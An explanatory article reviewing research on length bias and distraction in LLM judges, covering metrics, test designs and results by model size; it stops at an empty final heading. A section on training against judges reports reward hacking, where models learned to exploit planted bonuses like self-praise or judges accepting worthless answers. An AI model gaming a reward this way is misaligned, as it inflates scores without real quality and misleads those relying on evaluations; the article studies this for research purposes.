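# Are More Capable LLM Judges Less Swayed by Length and Irrelevant Text?

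## What does it mean for an AI judge to be swayed by length or irrelevant text?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to score an answer or pick the better of two. Researchers and developers use LLM judges when no simple program can check an answer, as with an essay or advice, and human raters would be too expensive or slow. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) helped to popularise the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that, excluding ties, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, compared with 81% agreement between two human experts.

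A judge needs no special training, and the whole setup can be a prompt of a few lines. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one that contains a news article, two summaries of it, the question "which summary is better?" and an instruction to reply "Summary 0" or "Summary 1" without giving reasons. This is pairwise judging, a choice between two answers. In pointwise judging, the model sees one answer at a time and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments when there are many answers to rank, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, but it can miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

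The pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues used is longer. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but also includes the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Considering detail while ignoring length is hard because a more detailed answer is nearly always longer.

Judges have three main uses. In benchmarks, they compare or score the answers of competing models to rank the models. When developers prepare training data, they use judges to grade large numbers of machine-written answers and keep the good ones. Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many answers and the ones that score well become more likely.

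### Fuller answers, padding and distraction

Suppose a user asks what the central dogma of molecular biology is, which processes it involves and who named it. One answer explains transcription (from DNA to RNA) and translation (from RNA to proteins) and credits Francis Crick with the name. Another explains both processes but doesn't say who named it. The first answer is longer, and a judge is correct to prefer it because the extra words answer part of the question.

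Zheng and colleagues used the same question for a different comparison. Both answers covered everything, including Crick, but one listed transcription and translation twice, the second time in different words. This repetition is padding, which is text that makes an answer longer without adding useful content. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, picked the padded answer and called it more detailed. Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a change in the verdict caused by an answer's length rather than its quality.

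Distraction is a change in the verdict caused by material that has no bearing on which answer is better. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, give an example adapted from CALM, a 2024 test suite that alters judging prompts in twelve ways. Two assistants disagree about whether 3.8 or 3.11 is the larger number, and the prompt includes a remark that the assistant with the wrong answer loves pasta, especially with homemade tomato sauce. Padding can make an answer look more thorough at a quick reading, but this remark is outside both answers and makes neither look better. There is therefore no reason to assume that a judge that resists padding will also resist distraction.

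### Why length is a hard case

Longer answers are often better answers, so a link between length and verdicts does not prove bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, compares answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and its position in the order. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking on one dataset and 3.00 places on another, made up of conversations. This may be length bias, or the longer answers may have more often mentioned something a patient or doctor needed to know.

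A correlation between length and score can be misleading evidence of bias. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six judges mark model-written answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in most cases with a marking scheme. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a typical rank correlation of +0.60 to +0.74, depending on the judge. But the answers came from two families of models whose average marks were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868 of the maximum, even though the first wrote about 230 characters per answer and the second about 520. Lin attributes the correlation to completeness, since an answer that meets more of the marking criteria is both longer and better. The comparison between families gives no support for the strong bias that the correlation alone would suggest, but it doesn't rule out a small one, because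 a small bonus for length could have hidden slightly worse substance in the wordier family's answers.

Earlier work on general chatbot questions suggests something similar. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that researchers split a model's win rate into a part that depends on the amount of information and a part that does not, and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information.

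The direction of the link between length and quality also varies. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 collections of answer pairs with the better answer labeled. The preferred answer tended to be the more verbose one in Nectar and the less verbose one in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that consistently favors long answers would therefore look more accurate than it is on Nectar and less accurate than it is on PPE Best-of-K.

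Human verdicts are not a neutral standard. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and LLM evaluators across several languages, both leaned towards longer answers, and the humans did so slightly more. A judge that agrees with people may therefore share their bias. Experiments are more informative when they lengthen an answer without changing its content and check whether the verdict changes.

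### What "more capable" can mean

Researchers use at least four indicators of a judge's capability: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the release date, whether the judge reasons at length before its verdict, and its accuracy on judging benchmarks. The same judges can rank differently depending on the indicator.

Parameter count is most useful for comparing the capability of models within one family. Cao and colleagues tested 21 judges, including three Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which agreed with the reference labels in 63.79%, 66.74% and 70.79% of cases, respectively. Llama-4-Scout, from a different family, agreed in only 66.91% of cases, although it has about four times as many total parameters as the largest of the three.

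Release dates have a similar weakness. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports Cohen's kappa on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs in which only one answer is correct. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose across successive OpenAI models, from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model older than GPT-5.4, scored 0.653.

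Whether reasoning helps a judge seems to depend on what other information it has. When Lin's judges had the marking scheme, more reasoning effort changed their average marks by at most 0.006 of the maximum. Effort mattered more without the official answers, when one judge's marks differed from the earlier consensus by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. A judge with no answer key has to work out the right answer itself, which gives a more able model an advantage.

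A judge's accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor measure of whether length sways it, and can even reward a length bias. In *JudgeBench* (2024), the correct answers average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561. A judge gains nothing there by favouring long or short answers, so its score is little help in detecting whether it does. The designers of RewardBench, another widely used benchmark, tried to control for length by making the correct answers no longer than the incorrect ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge that ignored the content and always chose the shorter answer would therefore beat chance.

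### When the judge supplies the reward

A biased judge ranks some models too high in a benchmark. If its scores are used as rewards in training, the bias also changes the model, which learns whatever the judge rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training raises this sum but doesn't ensure that the increase comes from quality. When the bias term grows while quality stagnates or falls, researchers call this reward hacking.

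To observe this, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge's scores by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on those scores. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

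A benchmark with its own LLM judge may miss such damage. After training on a second dataset, the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark of this kind, against 8.5 for the model trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors the same habits.

Length was not one of the planted features, and a fixed bonus is cruder than a real judge's biases. But the same paper cites reports of length bias and self-praise from real training runs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes earlier findings on reward models, which learn from human preferences to give an answer a single score. Some scored longer answers higher even when the extra text did not make the answers more helpful.

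A more accurate judge is not necessarily harder to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models against judges that sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace, as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The models exploited the more accurate of two related judges more often. The flaw a model exploited first depended on how often the model already produced the worthless answers that flaw let through, multiplied by how often the judge accepted them. Models should therefore easily discover a judge's preference for length, since any model can write more.

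### Competing readings of a decline

Some recent measurements suggest that length now has very little effect on judges. *Reliability without Validity* found an effect below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges, but it used a single benchmark and warns against generalising. If today's judges are in fact less sensitive to length than those of 2023, there are at least three possible explanations.

One possibility is that newer judges are robust. They respond to content, so padding doesn't change their verdicts and a fuller answer still wins. Stability alone would not show this because, as Chen and colleagues observe, a judge that always returned the same verdict would pass any test of stability. They had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. At a comparable level of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that left the substance alone, but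 changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered what was claimed.

A second explanation is overcorrection. Judges may now penalize padding, or long answers in general, and so reject a good answer for being wordy. Many tests would miss this. Lukassen and colleagues note that CALM pads only the worse of the two answers, so a judge biased against length chooses the better answer there just because it is shorter. The mistake shows only when the better answer is padded. Using such a judge to supply the reward in training would push models towards short answers that leave things out.

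The third is a shift to subtler features that go with length, such as headings, bullet points and elaboration. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes judges that, when assessing answers about images, favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. Such a judge could stop rewarding plain repetition and still reward specific, false detail.

A single judge can show signs of more than one of these explanations. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) scored preferences from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, slightly favoured the shorter answer when the longer one contained mostly filler (−0.12), and it nearly always recognised when a longer answer was more complete. That looks like robustness, perhaps with slight overcorrection. But when two answers had the same content, the judge strongly preferred the one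 with formatting to the one in plain prose (+0.68).

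## How is this sensitivity measured?

Researchers can look for a link between length and verdicts in existing answers, or they can edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes. Existing answers are easy to use and typical of what judges see, but their length and quality vary together. Editing keeps the content nearly fixed, but the result depends on which answer the researcher edits and how.

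### Correlation between length and verdict

*Reliability without Validity* uses existing answers. For each pair of answers A and B, let d be the length of A minus the length of B. Let v be the verdict, coded for example as 1 if the judge picks A, −1 if it picks B and 0 for a tie. The measure of length bias is the Pearson correlation between d and v:

r = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² × Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²]

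Here d̄ and v̄ are the averages over all pairs. The correlation lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the judge tends to pick the longer answer. Its square is the share of the variation in verdicts that a straight-line relationship with length explains. The largest correlation in the paper is about 0.01, which explains about 0.01% of the variation.

The judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, which keeps a preference for position from being mistaken for a preference for length. A judge that always picks the first answer will pick the longer one in one order and the shorter one in the other, so its two verdicts cancel out in the sum.

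Showing both orders does not separate length from quality. A positive correlation may therefore still reflect better content, and a correlation of zero does not prove that a judge is neutral. Length and quality could be unrelated in the dataset, or the judge could be marking long answers down just enough to offset their better content. A regression can remove part of the effect of quality, and some benchmarks use one to correct their win rates.

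### Signed scores on expanded answers

An expansion pair avoids most of this problem. It consists of an answer and a longer version of the same answer that says nothing more of use, so the right verdict is a tie. Soumik built 50 such pairs from questions on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The score for a judge is

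b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

It runs from −1, if the judge always picks the shorter version, to +1, if it always picks the longer one.

Suppose a judge sees 50 expansion pairs and picks the longer answer in 30, the shorter in 8, and calls 12 a tie. Its score is 30/50 − 8/50 = 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44, a clear preference for length.

Ties count in the denominator, so judges that behave differently can get the same score. A judge that picked the longer answer 22 times and called the other 28 pairs a tie would also score +0.44. So would one that picked the longer answer 36 times, the shorter 14 times and never declared a tie. The first judge is right more than half the time and the second is never right, so it helps to know the number of ties as well as the score.

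Fifty pairs also leave a lot of uncertainty. For the invented judge, a 95% confidence interval would run from about +0.23 to +0.65. Fifty pairs would therefore be enough to show that the judge prefers longer answers, but not to rank it against another judge that scored +0.30.

### Flips, robustness and consistency

In practice, judges mostly compare answers with different content, one of which may be better. What matters then is whether padding can overturn a verdict that the judge would otherwise give. CALM, the test suite that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measures this with three judgments of each pair. The judge first compares the original answers, giving verdict y. It then compares them again with no change, giving y′, and once more after the edit, giving ŷ. Over n pairs, the robustness rate (RR) and the consistency rate (CR) are

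RR = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

CR = (1/n) Σ 1[y′ᵢ = yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they differ, so the robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and 1 − RR is the share that flip.

The consistency rate is needed because language models choose words partly at random and can contradict themselves when given the same prompt twice. A setting called temperature controls much of this randomness. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at 0.7, which leaves a fair amount of it. Lukassen and colleagues later used 0 where the provider allowed it, but some verdicts still changed when the test was repeated.

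Ye and colleagues report the two rates separately. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other to get the excess, the share of verdicts that the edit changes beyond those that change anyway:

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose a judge repeats 96% of its verdicts when it sees the same prompts again but keeps only 88% after padding. With 500 pairs, 60 verdicts would change after padding, but about 20 would have changed without it, so the excess is 8 percentage points.

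Correcting for verdicts that change even when the input stays the same can make a large difference. In CALM's distraction results, GPT-4-Turbo kept 72.9% of its verdicts when irrelevant remarks were added and 85.6% when nothing was changed. The remarks therefore appear to account for only about 13 of the 27 percentage points of changed verdicts.

Using the robustness rate alone can also rank judges in the wrong order. Lukassen and colleagues compared LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without generating text and almost never change a verdict by chance. The robustness rate favoured the median typed decision model over the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests, but the excess favoured it in only three.

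A high consistency rate does not show that a judge is unbiased, because a judge can repeat the same bias each time. *Reliability without Validity* found a judge that was almost perfectly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but its choices between the first and second position were 19 percentage points away from an even split.

The excess can be slightly too low because a random change sometimes reverses a change that padding caused. If padding alone would flip 10% of verdicts and chance independently flips 10%, the two cancel out in 1% of cases. As a result, 18% of verdicts differ from the original rather than 20%, and the excess is 8 points when the true effect is 10. The error is small for judges that are mostly consistent.

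An excess can also arise by chance, and Lukassen and colleagues test for this. If the edit had no effect, the verdict on the edited prompt would be another verdict on the same pair, and it wouldn't matter which of the later verdicts was labeled the repetition. They therefore shuffle these labels at random within each item 10,000 times and count how often the excess is at least as large as the observed one.

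Even a real effect may be too small to matter, so they report a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points. They describe this threshold as a judgment call and also give results for 2 and 10 points. If changes from padding and from repetition are independent, the interval for the invented judge with an excess of 8 points would run from about 1 to 15 points with 100 pairs and from about 6 to 10 with 1,000. Only the larger test would therefore establish a bias.

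Flips miss any effect that is too weak to reverse a verdict. For typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues therefore also calculate the average shift in probability,

Δp = (1/n) Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer before the edit and p̂ the probability after it. In four of their tests, which covered fake citations, answer order, claimed majorities and emotional tone, the median model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts although the probability moved by more than 0.10. This was about as common as a flip. Such hidden shifts are harmless if only the verdict counts, but they matter if the probability serves as a reward in training.

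### CALM's questions and prompts

For the padding test, Ye and colleagues took 500 questions from two collections of mathematics problems and one of school science questions. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to write two correct, complete answers to each, as close as possible in length, but with one less clear and coherent than the other. One question is about the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. The worse answer rambles in slang and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude", but it reaches the same result as the better answer, which works through the problem in plain steps.

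GPT-4-Turbo then lengthened the worse answer by "adding sentences and phrases that are relevant to the topic but semantically redundant". The prompt forbade new information and changes of style. If the model followed these instructions, the longer answer is more repetitive but no more informative.

The distraction test uses 439 other questions, taken from datasets for training models on preferences. The questions range from programming to role play, and each has a preferred and a rejected answer. After the two answers, the researchers add the remark about an assistant's love of pasta and a line about desserts from other countries. In one version, the remark is about the assistant that gave the preferred answer, and in the other, it is about the assistant that gave the rejected one.

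CALM gives the judge the same instructions in both tests. They closely follow the prompt of Zheng and colleagues, including its warning to ignore length, and require a short explanation followed by a verdict. They also tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers and the assistants' names. CALM therefore measures the length bias that remains after an explicit warning. The instructions include no explicit warning about irrelevant remarks, only a general request to be objective.

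A judge's results on padding and distraction are also hard to compare because verdicts flip more easily when the two answers are close in quality, and answers in the preference data are often closer. For example, one question in that data is "How far are you from Paris?" The preferred answer explains that an AI has no physical location, and the rejected one says the AI isn't sure how far away it is. Ye and colleagues suggest that such small differences make verdicts on this data easier to change.

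Lukassen and colleagues provide evidence for this from typed decision models, whose probabilities show how sure they were before the edit. Excluding two tests that flipped even confident verdicts, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. A judge may therefore keep more verdicts after padding than after a distraction because the padded pairs were easier, even if it is no better at ignoring padding.

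### Which answer gets the padding

CALM pads only the worse answer, so it can detect a judge that favors padding but not one that penalizes it. A test that pads only the better answer can detect only the penalty.

| How the judge treats padding | Padding on the worse answer | Padding on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it | Verdicts flip to the worse answer | Verdicts stay |
| Punishes it | Verdicts stay | Verdicts flip to the worse answer |
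| Ignores it | Verdicts stay | Verdicts stay |

Lukassen and colleagues also ran CALM's padding prompt on the better answers, again for 500 pairs, because only a judge that ignores padding keeps its verdicts in both tests. They reported the two results separately, since averaging them would hide the direction of the bias.

The table assumes that the judge initially picked the better answer. If it picked the worse one, a bias against padding could make it switch to the better one, which lowers the robustness rate even though the verdict is now correct. This is rare in CALM's mathematics and science questions, where the 2026 LLM judges were initially 94 to 98% accurate, but it is more of a concern in the preference data, where they were initially 72 to 80% accurate. Comparing accuracy before and after the edit shows which way the verdicts moved.

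A test that adds a cue only to the worse answers can even make a bias look like good judgment. When Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the worse answers, the accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 0.66 to 0.81. Accuracy fell to 0.41 when they added the citations to the better answers instead. The models were avoiding citations in both cases.

The order of the answers also affects the measurement. In CALM's released data, the better answer always comes first, so the padded one is always second. A judge that favors the first answer would seem both accurate and resistant to padding. Lukassen and colleagues instead placed the better answer first in half the pairs.

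If a judge changes its verdict after the better answer is padded, that still does not prove bias. CALM's better answers are better because they are clearer, and repetition can make an answer less clear. If padding removes most of the difference between the two answers, a careful reader might change their verdict too. Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts on the edited pairs, and they acknowledge that the rewrites may change more than intended.

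### Truncation pairs

A judge that picks the shorter version of an expansion pair may be penalizing filler or penalizing long answers in general. To distinguish the two, Soumik added 25 truncation pairs. Each contains a thorough answer, 485 words on average, and a copy cut at the end of a sentence to about 40% of that length. The longer answer in these pairs is more complete, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the judge picks it.

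| Expansion pairs | Truncation pairs | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the longer answer | Prefers the complete answer | The judge favours length, and may or may not recognise completeness |
| Mostly ties | Prefers the complete answer | The judge responds to content |
| Prefers the shorter answer | Prefers the complete answer | The judge penalises filler but values completeness |
| Prefers the shorter answer | Prefers the cut answer | The judge favours short answers in general |
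| Mostly ties | Mostly ties | The judge fails to notice missing content |

Truncation pairs are a poor test of a judge that favors length, since it would pick the longer answer whether or not it detected the missing content. They are a better test of overcorrection, but an easy one, because losing 60% of an answer is a serious defect and a judge with a moderate bias against long answers could still pick the complete version. The cut answer also stops early, so a judge might choose correctly only because the complete answer has an ending. A harder test would remove a single necessary point and leave the rest intact.

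There were also so few pairs that one verdict changes the result by 4 percentage points. The complete answer always came first, which would help a judge that favoured the first position, but Soumik found very little position bias in these judges.

### Confusing the slot with the length

A signed score is only correct if the researcher knows which answer is longer. In the first version of *Judging the Judges*, Soumik put the expanded answers in slot A and calculated how often the judge preferred A minus how often it preferred B. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, the model that wrote the expansions had produced a text shorter than the original. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have chosen A 34 times and B 16 times, scoring +0.36 instead of +1.

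The error changed the paper's conclusion about length. In the first version, all five judges seemed to prefer shorter answers, with scores from −0.20 to −0.76. In the revision, the longer answer is identified by counting tokens, and three of the five scores became positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from −0.24 to +0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers shrank from −0.76 to −0.12.

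The corrected scores may still mislead, because the revision keeps the 16 reversed pairs. In those pairs the longer text is the original and the shorter one is a failed expansion, which could be worse for reasons other than its length. Relabelling 16 of 50 pairs can move a score by at most 0.64, and three judges' scores moved by exactly that much, as they would if these judges had picked the longer answer in all 16. Claude Sonnet 4 would then have scored about −0.65 on the 34 genuine expansions, a far stronger preference for the shorter answer than its corrected score of −0.12 suggests. This is inferred, not reported. Some scores with other prompts moved by more than 0.64, so relabelling those 16 pairs cannot have been the only change between the versions. Separate scores for the 34 pairs would show whether the inference is right.

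## Do larger judges resist padding better than smaller ones?

Within a family of models, larger judges usually keep more of their correct verdicts when the worse answer is the longer one. It is less clear that they have a weaker preference for length. Small judges are often poor at telling good answers from bad ones, and padding easily overturns a verdict based on only a slight preference for the better answer.

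### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

Zheng and colleagues tested three judges with a "repetitive list" attack. They selected 23 answers with numbered lists from the responses to MT-Bench, their set of 80 open-ended questions. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers put the new version before the old one, so a list of five points became a list of ten with each point made twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

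Chance cannot explain a gap this wide, even with only 23 answers. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 73% to 98% for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, and from 2% to 27% for GPT-4. All three judges also declared a tie when they compared an answer with an exact copy of itself, so they could recognise equal answers in obvious cases.

The result is weaker evidence about size, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's parameter count and GPT-4 differed from the other two in training as well as scale. GPT-4 was also more consistent in general. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, it gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases, compared with 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1.

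Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, found something close to the reverse. For their benchmark, CoBBLEr, 16 models answered 50 questions and then judged one another's answers in pairs. Each judge saw more than 5,000 pairs, in both orders. The length score is the share of verdicts that went to the longer answer, so 0.5 means no preference. Averaging the published scores within the four size groups gives this picture:

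| Size of judge | Judges | Average length score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion parameters (including GPT-4) | 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| 40 to 70 billion | 4 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
| 12 to 13 billion | 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 6 | 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.63 |

Human raters scored 0.52. The largest judges had the strongest preference for long answers, although GPT-4 and ChatGPT were much less affected by distractions than most smaller judges.

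These answers were not padded, so the larger judges may have preferred the longer ones because they were better. Koo and colleagues tried to rule this out by analyzing answers from large and small models separately. GPT-4's length score was 0.71 for the large models' answers and 0.46 for the small models'. That gap of 0.25 is several times GPT-4's overall distance from 0.5, though Koo and colleagues describe such differences as small. One would expect such a gap if the longer answers from large models were better. They also report that all the models' answers were about equally similar to reference answers, but this is weak evidence of equal quality because a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one.

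The small judges' low scores are misleading too. Baize, which has 7 billion parameters, picked the second answer in both orders for 95% of pairs. That alone keeps its length score near 0.5, so its score of 0.49 reflects position bias. Alpaca, which has 13 billion parameters and scored 0.47, did the same for 82% of pairs. Position determined GPT-4's choice for only 23% of pairs, so any length preference could affect its score far more.

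CALM's padding test of 2024 does not settle the matter, because it included no small judges. Ye and colleagues left them out on the grounds that weaker models may judge too randomly. Their published rates give the following excess for each judge:

| Judge | Robustness rate after padding | Consistency rate | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 99.9% | 4.7 |
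| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 99.0% | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 97.0% | 8.3 |
| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 88.4% | 99.4% | 11.0 |

GPT-4o clearly did better than ChatGPT, but with 500 pairs the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4-Turbo could be due to chance. Qwen2 had the largest excess despite its 72 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also varied the amount of padding and found that robustness fell as the answers got longer. Some judges rated the very long answers less favorably, and others rated them more favorably.

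*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) found that length began to hurt a judge's accuracy noticeably once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. The judge was Llama-3-8B, trained on 268,000 human preferences. This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and a stronger judge might have a higher threshold or none. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still used a ratio of 2 as the limit to keep length from interfering with its tests of other biases.

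### Qwen3 and MiniMax judges

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compares sizes more directly. It tests four Qwen3 judges, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of another model, MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). Its padding test uses LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other does not. The test adds the same generic, harmless text each time, whereas CALM has a model rewrite each answer to make it longer.

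Length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Yang, Hou and Yang conclude that stronger judges are less biased but not free of bias.

The judges at the two ends of this comparison come from different families, which differ in training and design as well as in size. Yang, Hou and Yang report no padding figures for the Qwen3 judges with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so length bias might have dropped at the first increase in size, declined gradually, or stayed high in all four Qwen3 judges. They also do not state which answer they padded or exactly what the score counts, so the 0.547 is hard to compare with CALM's flip rates.

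The paper's statistical tests compare each judge's accuracy with that of the next one in its series on three datasets of answer pairs, with a correction for the number of tests. Across the 18 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly only between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar (from 0.463 to 0.617) and on a sample of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Qwen3-32B, which is eight times the size of the 4-billion-parameter judge, scored 0.678 on LLMBar, only 0.061 higher.

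They also report a correlation of −0.957 between a judge's accuracy on LLMBar and how often it changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. This result concerns position rather than length, and it is based on eight judges, four of which are versions of the same model with similar accuracy.

Accuracy on LLMBar also partly measures robustness, so some link between the two is built in. About three quarters of the benchmark's pairs are adversarial, meaning the answer that ignores the instruction often looks better on the surface. A judge swayed by appearances will therefore score badly even before anyone adds padding.

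Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 0.463 is slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the 95% interval reaches 0.511. When Yang, Hou and Yang sampled several verdicts on each pair, the Qwen3 judges made nearly the same mistakes every time, with error correlations between 0.944 and 0.972. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only to 0.482. This suggests the judge was making systematic errors, not simply guessing. The cause could be length, position, polish or a misreading of the instructions.

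On PandaLM, a broader set of 894 pairs, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.779 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.769. Because the two judges are nearly equally accurate on those pairs, adding padding to them would be a much better test of whether size itself reduces length bias.

### Why weak judging can look like length bias

A simple model makes the problem clearer. Suppose a judge compares a better answer with a worse but longer one and arrives at a score of

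s = kq − bℓ

Here q is the true difference in quality between the two answers, and ℓ is how much longer the worse one is. The number k measures how well the judge detects quality, and b measures how strongly it favors longer answers. The judge picks the better answer if s is positive.

A padding test can make a weaker judge look more biased than a stronger one even when both are equally attracted to length. For example, two judges with b = 1 might compare a pair of answers with q = 2 and ℓ = 1. If the stronger judge has k = 1, then s = 2 − 1 = 1 and it still picks the better answer. If the weaker judge has k = 0.25, then s = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the padding makes it pick the worse one.

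This may also explain why GPT-3.5 failed 91.3% of the time on the repetitive lists while ChatGPT, a closely related model, kept 90.0% of its verdicts in CALM. The repetitive list attack compares two answers with the same content, so q is close to zero and even a slight preference for length decides the verdict. In CALM, by contrast, the padded answer is less clear than the other answer to begin with.

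The distinction matters in training but hardly matters for a benchmark, where a wrong verdict distorts the ranking whatever its cause. A model rewarded by the judge can keep adding words, so ℓ can grow until bℓ exceeds kq even for the stronger judge. A judge that resists moderate padding only because it is sensitive to quality can therefore still favor padded answers once the model learns to make them long enough.

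Other experiments show that small judges often fail for reasons unrelated to length. Cao and colleagues excluded Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B from their main analysis because both picked the second answer about 80% of the time, even after the answers were swapped. The 0.8B model agreed with the reference labels only 47.90% of the time.

Small judges sometimes give no usable verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the verdicts of twelve judges. Llama-3.1-8B returned a readable verdict 74.3% of the time, against 97.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 73.2% of the time, against 87.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. When missing verdicts are counted as errors, the two small judges agreed with the human verdict in 27.8% and 31.7% of cases, while always answering "tie" would have matched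 it in 47.7%.

Larger size did not remove the preference for length there either. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than the human annotators did. Only three of the twelve have 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same size class as Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, so at least seven of the nine larger judges must have favoured longer answers more often than the humans did.

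Zhou and colleagues try to separate the two problems. They call it a judgment error when a judge misjudges quality because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, and a judgment bias when an irrelevant feature changes the verdict while quality stays the same. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, counts only the verdicts that were correct before the edit and reports the share that become wrong:

BSR = (correct before and wrong after) / (correct before)

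The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) doesn't penalize a judge for pairs it misjudged before the edit, which removes some but not all of the effect of poor judging. A judge that guessed at random each time would get half the pairs right before the edit and then get half of those wrong after it, so its BSR would be 50% even though it had no bias. Subtracting the share of verdicts that change when the same comparison is repeated would help, but a weak judge may also change its verdict after any rewording, whether or not it makes the answer longer.

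For the length test, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers that humans had compared and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to shorten the preferred answer and lengthen the rejected one. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 66.0% of its correct verdicts, well above what guessing could produce. Qwen3-8B lost 41.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 36.2%. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, lost 22.5% and 13.0%.

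The way the researchers selected the pairs probably favours strong judges. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair again, and the researchers kept only the 291 of 500 on which it still agreed with the humans. The filter was meant to remove pairs in which the rewriting had damaged the better answer, but it also removed any pair in which length had led Gemini 2.5 Pro to prefer the worse one. Judges that resemble it will look more robust on the remaining pairs.

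### Small and large judges from the same family

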